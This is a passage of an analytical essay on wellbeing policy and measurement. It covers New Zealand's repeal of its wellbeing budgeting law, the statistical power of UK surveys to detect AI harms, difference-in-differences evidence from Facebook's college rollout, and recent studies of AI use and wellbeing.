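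New Zealand's *Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Act 2020* required the finance minister, before each year's Budget, to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide it and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. Alongside the Budget, the minister had to explain how the objectives had guided the government's decisions. The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental and cultural wellbeing, and to anything else the government thought relevant.

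The Act also required the Treasury to prepare a report on the state of wellbeing in New Zealand, first by the end of 2022 and then at least every four years. The Treasury had to use indicators to describe how wellbeing had changed, whether it was sustainable and what threatened it. The Treasury's chief executive had to sign a statement that officials had chosen the indicators using their "best professional judgements".

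The Auditor-General, who audits public bodies for Parliament, supported the idea but saw weaknesses in the bill. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Submission on the Public Finance (Wellbeing) Amendment Bill* (2019) questioned whether the Treasury had the expertise to decide which indicators were "appropriate", and suggested that Parliament could help choose what the wellbeing report covered. It also objected that nobody outside the Treasury would have to check the report. The government's financial statements follow independent accounting standards and are independently audited, and the Auditor-General thought similar assurance would make people more willing to accept the wellbeing report. The final Act dropped the word "appropriate" but did not require an independent check.

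### The only wellbeing report

The Treasury published *Te Tai Waiora*, its first report under the Act, in 2022. In it, officials described wellbeing analysis as "economics done well", a phrase Sudden and Campbell (2025) quoted in *Public Finance Amendment Bill* to argue against the repeal. According to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an opinion piece in favour of wellbeing budgets, the main problems the report identified were mental wellbeing, education, and the quality and affordability of housing. The natural environment was also deteriorating, partly because of intensive resource use.

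Mental health had been a budget priority since 2019, but housing was left off the original list even though the dashboard had indicated a problem. Neither supports much of a conclusion about the budgets, because the Act required a description of the country's wellbeing, not an evaluation of government spending. The second report was due by the end of 2026, but the repeal took effect a few months before then.

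### The government's case for repeal

National returned to power in late 2023 and at first met the law's formal requirements. The new finance minister, Nicola Willis, stated in the 2024 budget documents that the government's general policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives. An annex to those documents is titled "Government goals and wellbeing objectives", so Waatea News can't be right that the government had by then erased the word "wellbeing" from all its communications.

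The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) uses the 2024 declaration as evidence that the wellbeing objectives were redundant. Ministers already had to state their overarching policy goals and focus areas, and officials found it difficult to tell these apart from the wellbeing objectives. They also doubted that the objectives had made governments more accountable. The general requirement to state policy goals had lasted for decades under different governments because it was flexible, and a minister could still set wellbeing objectives without the law.

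The main argument against the wellbeing report was that it took up the Treasury's time. Every four years the Treasury had to produce this report and two others, one on long-term public finances and one on the state's investments. Like all departments, it also had to prepare a briefing on long-term issues in each three-year period. Officials wanted more freedom to study problems as they arose. They also thought the report partly duplicated work done elsewhere. The Ministry of Education, for example, already published extensive research on how young people were doing at school.

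Willis was blunter in public, saying in *Increased Transparency For Government Accounts* that Treasury staff should concentrate on economic and financial advice instead of reporting on "whether people have friends and whether their life has meaning and purpose". Statistical offices around the world ask similar questions about loneliness and eudaimonia, so Willis was objecting to the Treasury doing this work as much as to the duplication. Willis also argued that earlier governments had cared about wellbeing too, and that the way to improve it was through a stronger economy and better public services.

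Supporters of the bill outside government made a more fundamental criticism. In *Public Finance Amendment Bill*, written for the New Zealand Initiative, Clark (2025) argued that a minister with many wellbeing indicators and no weights can justify almost any policy by citing the indicator it improves and ignoring the ones it worsens. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this by putting every effect on a common scale. Dashboards do have this weakness, but the wellbeing budgets also had a cost-benefit tool, and as NZIER's warning shows, a ministry can choose convenient benefits there too.

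### How officials compared the options

Officials considered keeping the wellbeing objectives, removing them, or making the law stricter. To make it stricter, Parliament could have defined wellbeing more precisely or required ministers to state outcomes that the public could later hold them to. Officials scored both changes against the existing law in the impact statement.

| Criterion | Remove the objectives | Make the law stricter |
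|---|---|---|
| The public is better informed (counts double) | + | + |
| Requirements are comparable over time | − | + |
| Governments have flexibility | + | − |
| Requirements are likely to last | + | − |
| Officials' overall score | ++ | + |

Officials therefore expected the public to gain about equally from either change. If each plus counts as one point and each minus as minus one, removal scores 3 and a stricter law scores 1. Without the criterion of flexibility for governments, both score 2. Removal scored higher because officials valued ministers' freedom to present their priorities as they liked. That aim is legitimate, but giving it the same weight as consistency is odd for a law about public accountability.

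The Treasury also had an interest in the outcome because the repeal would reduce its workload, and the panel that reviewed its analysis was part of the Treasury. The panel still found that the analysis only partially met the required standard. Officials had consulted only the public service, the Auditor-General's office and Parliament's clerks, and the panel wanted broader consultation because the purpose of such reporting is "to provide accountability to the public". In a 2018 public consultation, most respondents had supported a legal requirement for wellbeing objectives, though many thought it would need support from both main parties to last.

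### The objections

After the bill reached Parliament in May 2025, the finance committee received 80 written submissions from the public and heard 13 people or groups in person.

NZCTU's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), from the country's main trade union federation, argued that careful management of public money is only a means to better lives. Without the wellbeing provisions, governments would be more likely to focus on accounting targets, such as the ratio of debt to GDP, because these are already prominent in the Act. A wellbeing report could also help people judge trade-offs, such as whether to reduce debt or spend more on hospitals.

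The federation answered each of the Treasury's complaints about the report. It argued that a single picture of how the country was doing was valuable even though other departments published some of the same data, and that if the work took too long, the Treasury could find a quicker way to do it or ask for more staff. The impact statement largely supports the federation's point about workload. According to the statement, the Treasury usually did far more than the law required for these reports, and could have shortened or combined them without changing the law.

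The same bill required the Treasury to disclose more about risks to the government's finances, such as rising construction costs. The *Public Finance Act Submission* from WEAll Aotearoa, which campaigns for an economy built around wellbeing, criticised this idea of risk as too narrow. The group wanted the Treasury to include the risks of not investing in people or nature, since neglecting preventive health care can also lead to large costs later. Leaving these risks out treats their cost as zero, although they would be harder to estimate than the cost of an overdue hospital.

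DPA's *NZ Parliament Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), from a disabled people's organisation, raised a more immediate concern, that disabled people's needs would receive less attention in budgets. It also warned of a loss of data, because the government planned to end the five-yearly census and the disability survey attached to it. The census plan threatened the data more than the repeal did, since the wellbeing law required the Treasury to publish a report but did not require anyone to run a survey. Sudden and Campbell, writing for a council of Christian social services, similarly feared that the effects of spending on Māori, Pacific, disabled and low-income people would become less visible.

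The McGuinness Institute (2025), a think tank, suggested as a compromise replacing "wellbeing" in the law with a general term such as "priorities" or "goals of government". Ministers of any party could then have used their own language but would still have had to explain how their stated aims had guided the Budget. This would have dealt with most of the Treasury's complaint about overlapping priorities.

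The committee recommended the bill by a majority and kept the repeal of the wellbeing duties. Labour dissented, calling the repeal "a retrograde step" that would make it harder for Parliament to hold the government to account (New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025)). The bill passed its final stages on 31 March 2026, when Willis dismissed wellbeing reporting as "hazy feel-good ideas" (National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026)). New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* received royal assent on 2 April and came into force on 1 July. It also removes the words "and wellbeing", which the 2020 law had added to a heading.

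### Did the budgets make a difference?

Little independent evidence shows that wellbeing budgeting changed what the government spent or how people's lives went. The most direct assessment is Derek Gill's 2024 article in a public administration journal, quoted in the Treasury's impact statement. Gill concluded that wellbeing budgeting did not appear to have made "any appreciable practical difference" to major budget decisions, apart from some small programmes. This is one expert's judgement, but nobody in the debate over the repeal produced a study that contradicted it.

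A better test would estimate what ministers would have funded otherwise. Researchers could compare the bids that ministries submitted before and after 2019 and check whether those with stronger evidence of wellbeing benefits became more likely to be funded. They could also check whether bids from several agencies succeeded more often than similar bids from one. The Treasury's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), an official disclosure statement, reports that no published review or evaluation informed the bill, so Parliament repealed the duties without a published official evaluation of what they had achieved.

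Both sides have cited trends in outcomes that prove very little. Clark points out that housing affordability, school attendance and hospital waiting lists got worse after 2017, while Waatea News blames record homelessness and higher unemployment on the later government's neglect of wellbeing. But the pandemic and a surge in inflation affected New Zealand under Labour, and some of their effects continued under National. Crediting or blaming either approach would require knowing how New Zealand would have fared under the other.

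### Stating aims, publishing data and acting on results

The 2020 law required ministers to state their objectives and the Treasury to publish data, but it did not require anyone to act on the results. If the Treasury had reported a sharp rise in loneliness, ministers could have kept the same objectives, spent nothing on loneliness, and still complied with the law.

A duty to state aims is the easiest of these to satisfy. Willis met it in 2024 by declaring that existing goals were also wellbeing objectives, which the law's loose wording allowed. The duty can still be useful, because a minister who has publicly promised to improve young people's mental health is easier to question about it later.

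A duty to publish data is harder to satisfy with wording alone, particularly when officials write the report independently of ministers. The impact statement acknowledged that ending the wellbeing report could leave the public with less information. The Treasury says it will keep publishing analysis of living standards, and the repeal doesn't affect the Living Standards Framework or CBAx, neither of which was in the 2020 law. But the Treasury can now choose when to publish and what to cover, which matters most when the results are embarrassing.

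New Zealand's 2018 child poverty law is a somewhat stronger model because it requires governments to set targets as well as measure and report progress. According to Waatea News, the Budget's child poverty report grew from 10 pages in 2019 to 13 in 2023, then shrank to a four-page booklet in 2024. According to the booklet, inflation and the cost of living had pushed child poverty up.

A duty to act would go further by fixing in advance what must happen if results are bad. A rigid version would be a poor fit for a national budget, because elected ministers have to weigh reducing loneliness against funding hospitals and limiting debt, and national averages change for many reasons that ministers don't control. A milder rule could require the government to respond to each finding by a set date, either with a plan or with its reasons for doing nothing. The employment office could accept a stricter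 rule for its AI adviser, because it controls the adviser and can compare job seekers who have it with those who don't. For example, it might promise to suspend the adviser if a trial showed that life satisfaction among job seekers who had it had fallen by more than an agreed amount relative to the comparison group.

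## Could national wellbeing statistics detect the effect of an AI system?

The employment office can test its adviser because it knows which job seekers have it. A national average mixes the people an AI system affects with everyone else, which makes the effect look smaller:

national change = share of people affected × average effect on them

Suppose an AI product lowers life satisfaction by 0.5 points among 5% of adults. Anglian Water estimates that sewage flooding inside the home lowers it by about the same amount. The national average would fall by 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 points. The ONS bulletin gives the average to one decimal place, so the published figure would usually stay the same.

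The harm would still be large. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so 2.75 million people would be worse off. At the Treasury's value of £13,000 per WELLBY, the loss would be about £18 billion a year.

### The smallest change the UK survey can find

Whether a survey can detect a change of 0.025 points depends on how many people answer, how it selects them and how widely their answers vary. ONS's *Personal well-being in the UK QMI* (2025) puts the sample for the quarterly wellbeing figures at about 20,000 people. O'Sullivan's *How has UK wellbeing changed over time* (2024) reports variances for life satisfaction equivalent to standard deviations of 1.7 to 1.8 points in the three survey years from April 2018 to March 2021.

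The third ingredient is the design effect, which measures how much precision a survey loses because it isn't a simple random sample. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, and statisticians give some answers extra weight to make the sample resemble the population. A design effect of 1.5, a reasonable assumption for a survey of this kind, means that 20,000 interviews are only as informative as about 13,300 from a simple random sample.

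The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a survey would usually find. If "usually" means 80% of the time, and a result counts as found when it is significant at the 5% level, the formula for comparing two quarters is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2 × design effect ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of people in each quarter. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of passing it. With an SD of 1.8, this gives

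2.8 × 1.8 × √(2 × 1.5 ÷ 20,000) = 0.062 points

A fall of 0.025 is well below this minimum, and the survey would detect it only about one time in five. A sample of 25,000 would lower the minimum only to 0.055. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed design effect, since the minimum is 0.050 with a design effect of 1 and 0.071 with 2. Readers can work out the true design effect from the confidence intervals and sample sizes in ONS's *Quality of information for quarterly personal well-being estimates* (2026).

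Pooling a full year's answers, from about 90,000 people, lowers the smallest detectable change to 0.029, which is still slightly too high. An older ONS guide gives the annual sample as more than 150,000, enough to lower it to about 0.023. The survey was therefore once large enough to detect this harm, but is now too small to do so reliably. The annual figures also appear about seven months after the year ends.

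Dividing the minimum detectable effect by the share of people affected gives the amount by which an AI system would have to lower their average wellbeing before the harm was detectable in the national average.

| Share of adults affected | Average effect needed, quarterly data | Average effect needed, annual data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 5% | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
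| 25% | 0.25 points | 0.12 points |
| 50% | 0.12 points | 0.06 points |

The fall of 6.2 points in the first row is implausibly large, because it would take someone of average satisfaction almost to the bottom of the scale. The last row is more encouraging, because the survey should detect the effect if half the population used a product that made them slightly less satisfied. It clearly detected a drop during the pandemic, when the annual average fell from 7.66 to 7.39 (O'Sullivan).

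These calculations cover only sampling error. Life satisfaction also rises seasonally, by an average of 0.6% between the first and second quarters, according to ONS's *Personal well-being quarterly estimates technical report* (2019). That is about 0.045 points, nearly twice the fall in the example, so anyone comparing winter with spring could easily mistake a harm for an improvement. Using the seasonally adjusted figures, or comparing with the same quarter a year earlier, avoids this problem.

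Falling response rates are harder to correct for. In January 2025 ONS classed the wellbeing figures as "official statistics in development" and advised extra caution about estimates of change. *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, May 2026* (2026) carried the label "accredited official statistics". Accreditation is reassuring about the quality of the figures, but it doesn't increase the sample size.

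### Looking at smaller groups and low scores

An auditor who knows roughly whom a product affects can look only at the group they belong to. Suppose everyone in the affected 5% belongs to an age group that makes up 10% of adults. Half of that group is affected, and its average falls by 0.25 points. The quarterly survey includes only about 2,000 people in the group, so the minimum detectable effect rises to 0.195. The survey would usually detect the fall, because looking only at this group makes the change in the average ten times larger but the minimum detectable effect only about three times larger.

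If the affected people are spread evenly across age groups, this approach makes the fall harder to detect, because it is still 0.025 within the group but the auditor now has only a tenth of the sample. Testing one group after another doesn't solve this. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has happened, so the auditor needs to name the group before looking at the data.

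Occupation might be a better guide than age to the effects of AI at work, and the survey records it. An occupation with 1% of adults would supply about 900 respondents a year, enough to detect a change of 0.29 points. However, clerks who lose their jobs to AI and find other work are counted under their new occupation, so the survey could show clerks as content even if those who lost their jobs are not.

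The most useful group to examine would be the people exposed to the AI system. If the survey identified them, an auditor could compare about 1,000 exposed respondents a quarter with the other 19,000 and detect a difference as small as 0.20 points, well below the loss of 0.5. Detecting the same harm in the national average would take about 122,000 respondents a quarter, six times the present number. Adding a good question about AI use would be far cheaper than enlarging the survey, although finding a difference between users and non-users wouldn't explain its cause.

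Another option is the UK's headline measure, the share of adults who rate their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Whether it detects harm better than the average does depends on how the harm is distributed. If half of the affected people drop by one point each, for an average loss of 0.5 points, only those who drop from 5 to 4 add to the share with low satisfaction. If 8% of the affected people had answered 5, the national share would rise by 0.2 percentage points, but the quarterly survey can reliably detect only rises of about 0.75 percentage points or more.

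The same average loss could also occur if one in ten of the affected people fell from 8 to 3 and the rest were unharmed. The share with low satisfaction would then rise from 5.0% to 5.5%. The quarterly survey would detect this rise a little less than half the time, and ONS would need about 45,000 respondents to detect it reliably in a single quarter. The annual survey, which can detect a rise of about 0.35 percentage points, would almost always detect it, but would detect the change in the average only about two times in three. The low-satisfaction share is therefore worth tracking for products that might severely harm a few users, such as companion chatbots, but it is poor at detecting mild harm.

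### Why a detected change wouldn't identify AI

The survey would almost certainly detect a fall of 0.1 points in the average over a year, but the fall could have causes other than AI, including changes to the survey itself. ONS interviewed everyone by telephone during the pandemic and resumed some face-to-face interviews in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. People tend to report higher wellbeing by telephone, so the return to face-to-face interviews could have slightly lowered the average just as chatbots were spreading, unless ONS's adjustments removed the whole difference.

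Trends can mislead in the same way. Average life satisfaction broadly followed GDP per head until the pandemic, as ONS pointed out in February 2026, and only GDP has fully recovered since. The gap opened in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so it would be a mistake to blame new technology for it.

A sudden change around a product launch is somewhat more persuasive. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to increase in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. These posts are directly connected to the product, whereas a national wellbeing average is not tied to any one product.

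It also doesn't record people's exposure to AI. The ONS list of subjects for its main wellbeing survey includes travel to work, union representation and benefit entitlement, but not AI. Adding a yes-or-no question would help, although people may not know that a search engine or an employer has used AI on them. Wrong answers make effects harder to detect. If half of the population uses AI, and a fifth of users and a fifth of non-users answer wrongly, a true difference of 0.5 points between the groups would appear as 0.3.

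Even with perfect records of use, comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people choose whether to use AI. Lonely people may be more likely to try a companion chatbot. Suppose its users started out 0.6 points less satisfied than other people, and the chatbot raised their satisfaction by 0.1. A survey would find users 0.5 points below non-users, and a careless reader would conclude that a helpful product was harmful.

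Comparing users with non-users can also hide a real effect, because AI affects people who don't use it. A man may be lonelier because his wife spends her evenings talking to a chatbot, and a translator may lose work to a system that only the clients use. If AI lowered satisfaction by 0.3 points in both groups, the difference between them would not change.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

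One way to account for people's choices is to use a panel, which follows the same people over time. Each person is compared with themselves, so it no longer matters that some people are always gloomier than others. Panels also measure change more precisely. If people's answers a year apart correlate at 0.5, following the same 20,000 people would reduce the minimum detectable change in the average from 0.062 to about 0.044 points.

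Britain already collects part of the repeated data an auditor would need. The Annual Population Survey uses the first and last interviews of the Labour Force Survey, which returns to the same households. But the Office for National Statistics recommends analysing the wellbeing answers only as separate snapshots, so an auditor would need either to show that the repeated answers were good enough to track change or to use another survey.

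A panel can't rule out events that change both AI use and wellbeing. Someone whose relationship ends may be unhappier and also have more free evenings to spend with a chatbot. The panel would show satisfaction falling as chatbot use rose, though the chatbot might not have contributed to the drop.

Staggered launches offer a way round this, because the date on which a product reaches a town or a workplace usually has little to do with any one person's love life. Researchers compare the change in places that have just received the product with the change over the same period in places still waiting for it. The method is called difference-in-differences:

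effect = (change where the product arrived) − (change where it had not yet arrived)

Suppose the employment service introduces its adviser in the north in January and in the south in July. Between December and June, average life satisfaction among job seekers rises from 5.9 to 6.3 in the north and from 6.1 to 6.4 in the south. The estimated effect is 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1 points. The south's higher starting level does not affect this estimate, and neither does a national improvement in the job market.

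The calculation relies on the parallel trends assumption that satisfaction in the north would also have risen by 0.3 without the adviser. Nobody can check this directly, but researchers can check whether satisfaction followed similar trends in the two regions before January. The employment service could also make the assumption much more plausible by drawing lots to decide which offices got the adviser first.

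This design also needs a larger sample. Small effects are already hard to detect in national surveys, and establishing their cause is harder. If a product launched in half of the country, and the UK survey interviewed 10,000 people in each half, the minimum detectable effect on the average in the launch areas would be about 0.12 points, twice the figure for a simple comparison of two quarters.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

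The best-known use of this method to study how a digital product affects mental health involves Facebook. Its founders opened it at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages, partly because server capacity was limited. Students needed an email address from a participating college to join, and the general public could not join until September 2006.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health. The dates for the first 100 colleges came from earlier research, and the rest came from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed each new college as it joined. The survey supplied more than 430,000 responses from 17 rounds between 2000 and 2008. Its organisers added the semester of Facebook's arrival to each response and then removed anything that could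 identify the college. This would be a useful precedent if an AI company or statistical office cited privacy as a reason not to link its data.

The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the economists counted everyone at a college as exposed once Facebook had arrived there. About 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005, so including non-users diluted the estimate very little. The method would not work for a product that few people used, because the dilution would be too great. The approach also has the advantage of capturing any effect on students who stayed off Facebook while their friends joined.

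Their main model was

poor mental health = college effect + survey-round effect + β × Facebook available + student characteristics + error

The college effect removes lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-round effect removes changes that affected all students alike. β then measures the change that followed Facebook's arrival. The outcome was an index that combined answers about symptoms, such as hopelessness and anxiety, with depression diagnoses and treatment.

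The index worsened by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues compare this with losing a job, which an earlier review suggests has an effect four to five times as large. They also estimate that the share of students with depression rose by 2 percentage points, from 25%. The effect was larger among students whose characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew the longer students had access to Facebook. It was also larger among students who lived off campus or weren't in a fraternity or sorority, which fits the explanation that Facebook encouraged students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's.

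On a life satisfaction scale with an SD of 1.8, an effect of 0.085 SD would be about 0.15 points. A product with that effect would have to reach about 40% of British adults before the change would usually be detectable in the quarterly average. The Facebook study had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.09 SD, despite its hundreds of thousands of responses. Students at the same college share a launch date and much else, so extra responses from one college add less information than responses from another college would.

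### Were the colleges comparable?

The main objection is to the study's assumption of parallel trends. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that Facebook reached elite universities first and many community colleges last, so much of the evidence comes from comparing students at colleges like Harvard with students at very different institutions. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, considers the study more promising than most research on social media but isn't persuaded by the result.

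Students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, and the gap between them and the last group was about as large as the estimated effect. Difference-in-differences subtracts that gap, but this works only if the two groups would have worsened by the same amount without Facebook, and they might have worsened by the same proportion. Suppose depression rose by a fifth everywhere, from 30% to 36% at elite universities and from 20% to 24% at community colleges. The estimated effect of Facebook would be 2 percentage points, even if it had done nothing.

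The result also depends on both of these groups. Leaving out the first lowers the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059 SD, and leaving out either one makes it statistically insignificant. The economists replied to Eckles that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students had used Facebook the longest and some evidence suggested that the effects were larger for people at higher risk. Eckles answered that a higher risk at the start was another reason to doubt that the groups would have followed parallel trends. Both sides accept that the drop in the estimate could easily be due to chance.

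Braghieri and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, and their estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077 SD, when they allowed each group to follow its own steady trend. Eckles replies that the estimates for the earlier years are too imprecise to rule out substantial divergence.

The economists' best answer is to compare students at the same college in the same survey round who had had Facebook for different lengths of time. A first-year student might have had it for one semester and a final-year student for more than three. This avoids comparing Harvard with a community college, and it still finds worse mental health with longer access. Its weakness is that final-year students differ from first-years in other ways, and those differences may change over time. Eckles leaves this analysis for another occasion.

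The study makes it more likely than not that early Facebook did some harm to students' mental health, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate also can't be applied to today's social media, still less to AI. Facebook in 2004 lacked many of the features it has now, and the economists warn against extending their estimates to features that came later.

### Products released everywhere at once

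A researcher who wanted to repeat the study with ChatGPT could not compare colleges that got access early, like Harvard, with those that got it later, like community colleges. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in many countries on the same day in November 2022, so there was no large group of similar people still waiting for access. Some people started using it later than others, but that was their choice, so the researcher would again be comparing people who differ in other ways.

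Competition makes the effect of a single AI system even harder to detect. Braghieri and colleagues benefited from studying Facebook when it had very few close substitutes. If a company held back a new chatbot in Scotland for six months, many Scots would use a rival, and the comparison with England would show only the effect of having one more chatbot to choose from. Companies also update their models often, sometimes under the same product name, so people who joined in different months may have used different models.

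Researchers could instead compare occupations or regions where AI can do more of the work with those where it can do less, before and after late 2022. This would not require a staggered launch. But office workers and care workers, for example, experienced the pandemic very differently, so there is little reason to expect their wellbeing to have followed parallel trends afterwards, even without AI.

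Staggered launches still happen on a smaller scale. Employers often introduce AI tools one office at a time, and school districts buy them in different years. Adoption within an office or school can also be nearly universal, as it was for Facebook on campus, which solves most of the dilution problem. An auditor would need the launch dates and a survey with enough people at each site before and after the launch. The survey has to start before the launch because the auditor can't collect baseline satisfaction data afterward.

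## What have studies of AI use and wellbeing found?

The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same people every year since 1984, so it recorded how satisfied German workers were long before AI reached their jobs. Few studies of AI have used data like this. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies on wellbeing, found in a search that ran to the end of 2024. It classed 54% as conceptual and only 28% as quantitative. Hardly any dealt with subjective wellbeing, and many of those that did were trials of tools designed to make people feel better, such as emotional support apps. These trials are a poor guide to the effects of a general assistant or a workplace system.

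### German workers before and after AI

In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, Konig and Stella (2025) scored occupations by how exposed their tasks were to AI. They then applied difference-in-differences to the German panel's answers from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. Wellbeing and health had followed similar trends in both groups before AI became widely available, which makes the comparison more believable.

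According to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*, economists found that exposure to workplace AI had no significant average effect on life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. Exposed workers reported slightly better physical health, particularly if they had no college degree, and worked slightly fewer hours without losing income or employment. The economists suggest that AI may have taken over some physically demanding work.

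This study is the best evidence on AI at work from a national survey, but it is mostly about older technology, because its data end two years before ChatGPT came out. It also covers a country with strong labour protection and slow uptake of AI, and leaves out younger workers. There seems to be no comparable panel study of British or American workers.

Scoring AI exposure by occupation also dilutes any effect. Suppose 30% of workers in exposed occupations actually use AI, compared with 10% in other occupations, and AI lowers its users' life satisfaction by 0.3 points. The two groups' average life satisfaction would then differ by only 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 points, which researchers could easily mistake for no effect.

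When the economists measured exposure to AI with workers' own reports instead of occupational scores, they found small negative effects on life and job satisfaction. The reports may better identify who works with AI, and so reveal harm that doesn't show up with the occupational scores. But unhappy workers may also be more likely to notice AI or blame it. The occupational scores avoid this problem, so I would give them more weight in judging whether AI causes harm, though not in judging how much it harms the people who use it.

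Most other research on workplace AI surveys people only once. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of research on the design of AI workplaces, found 87 papers on workers' wellbeing but almost no longitudinal evidence. Results from these one-off surveys also conflict. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* used data on more than 8,000 EU employees and found a weak association between workplace AI and lower life satisfaction and financial security. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* used a 2018 survey of Chinese workers and found an association between AI and better mental health, especially among low-skilled workers.

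Both results could be right, because the technologies differ. The European measure included software that allocates tasks and tracks staff, while the Chinese study attributed its result partly to better working environments in factories. An average over "workplace AI" would combine machines that lift heavy loads with software that times workers' breaks. Neither survey can establish a cause, since better-run firms may buy more AI and also treat their staff better.

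### Six months with Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) looks at individual users instead of occupations. The company surveyed people who use its chatbot, Claude, and reported that their wellbeing was usually more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026, and that 624 of them answered again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability (how able people felt), self-knowledge, relationships and intentionality (whether people used AI on purpose or out of habit). Anthropic matched the answers to records of each person's Claude use.

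People who used Claude more deliberately scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation associated with deliberate use, which is 13% for self-knowledge but only 3% for life satisfaction. The number of minutes, active days and conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. But among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, heavier users were slightly more satisfied and felt slightly more capable.

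The way Anthropic measured intentionality and amount of use may partly explain the contrast between them. People reported their wellbeing and intentionality in the same questionnaire, while the amount of use came from the company's records. Someone in a good mood may describe their life and their habits favourably, which would create a correlation between the two answers but not between either answer and the records. The questions also overlap, since a person who feels in control of their AI use probably feels in control of other things. Anthropic's finding would be stronger if intentionality in March predicted changes in wellbeing by September.

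Weak results for the amount of use also don't show that using Claude has no effect. Everyone in the sample used it, so the study could compare only lighter users with heavier ones. If using an AI assistant for a few minutes a day has a large effect and further use adds little, lighter and heavier users would have similar outcomes.

Studies that compare AI users with non-users may find differences that AI did not cause. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study, published in January 2026, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. If 10% of other people had it, the figure for daily users would be 13%. Depressed people may turn to chatbots more often, which could produce this result even if AI did no harm. Anthropic found that just under 70% of its users said life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public. The two findings are compatible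 because the studies asked different people different questions.

### The fall in capability

*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that capability was the only one of the four measures to fall significantly between March and September, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. That is about 2% of the scale's range, which would be about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale.

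The reported fall among people aged 18 to 24 was three times as large, at 0.27 points. Faisal and 虎嗅网 give this figure for capability as a whole, but *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives it for a single question about building new skills and knowledge, the part of the scale that fell most. The difference matters because a student between courses might truthfully report learning less without feeling any less able.

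Anthropic had no comparison group, so it couldn't tell whether capability also fell among people who didn't use Claude. Many young people start a new course or job in September, which can make anyone feel incompetent for a while. Those who increased their use of Claude reported slightly higher capability, which counts against the idea that heavier use caused the fall, but doesn't rule out an effect that all users shared. For example, Claude improved over those six months, and people who watched it do more of their work may have begun to judge their own abilities by a higher standard.

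The result could also be due to chance. If none of the four measures had truly changed and they varied independently, there would still be about a 19% probability (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would show a significant change at the 5% level.

Only 28% of the original sample answered in September. The fall is a comparison of the same 624 people at two times, so it doesn't matter if the people who dropped out felt more or less capable to begin with. It matters if their feelings changed differently. For the average change across all 2,192 people to be zero, the missing 1,568 would have needed to rise by only

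0.09 × 624 ÷ 1,568 = 0.036 points

Such a small rise is possible, but it is equally possible that some people left because they had become discouraged, in which case the true fall was larger.

Another weakness is that Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales. 凤凰网 reports that their internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to questions on the same scale correlate, was 0.60 to 0.69. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said validated measures would have been fairly easy to use, and doubted that the sample represented other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the company's conflict of interest but thought its results matched what he had observed.

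Interviews with some participants suggest that self-rated capability may be unreliable even on a better scale. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Yet 凤凰网 reports that people who described losing a skill did not rate themselves as less capable overall. They may have counted what they can do with Claude's help. 虎嗅网 reports that 69% of the new skills people described depended on AI. Someone who has forgotten how to write code by hand but produces twice as many programs could reasonably report being more capable or less, so an auditor who wanted to know about lost skills would have to test people's skills.

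### Two weeks without an AI assistant

Researchers can create the missing comparison group by taking AI away from a random subset of users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they had 306 people give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

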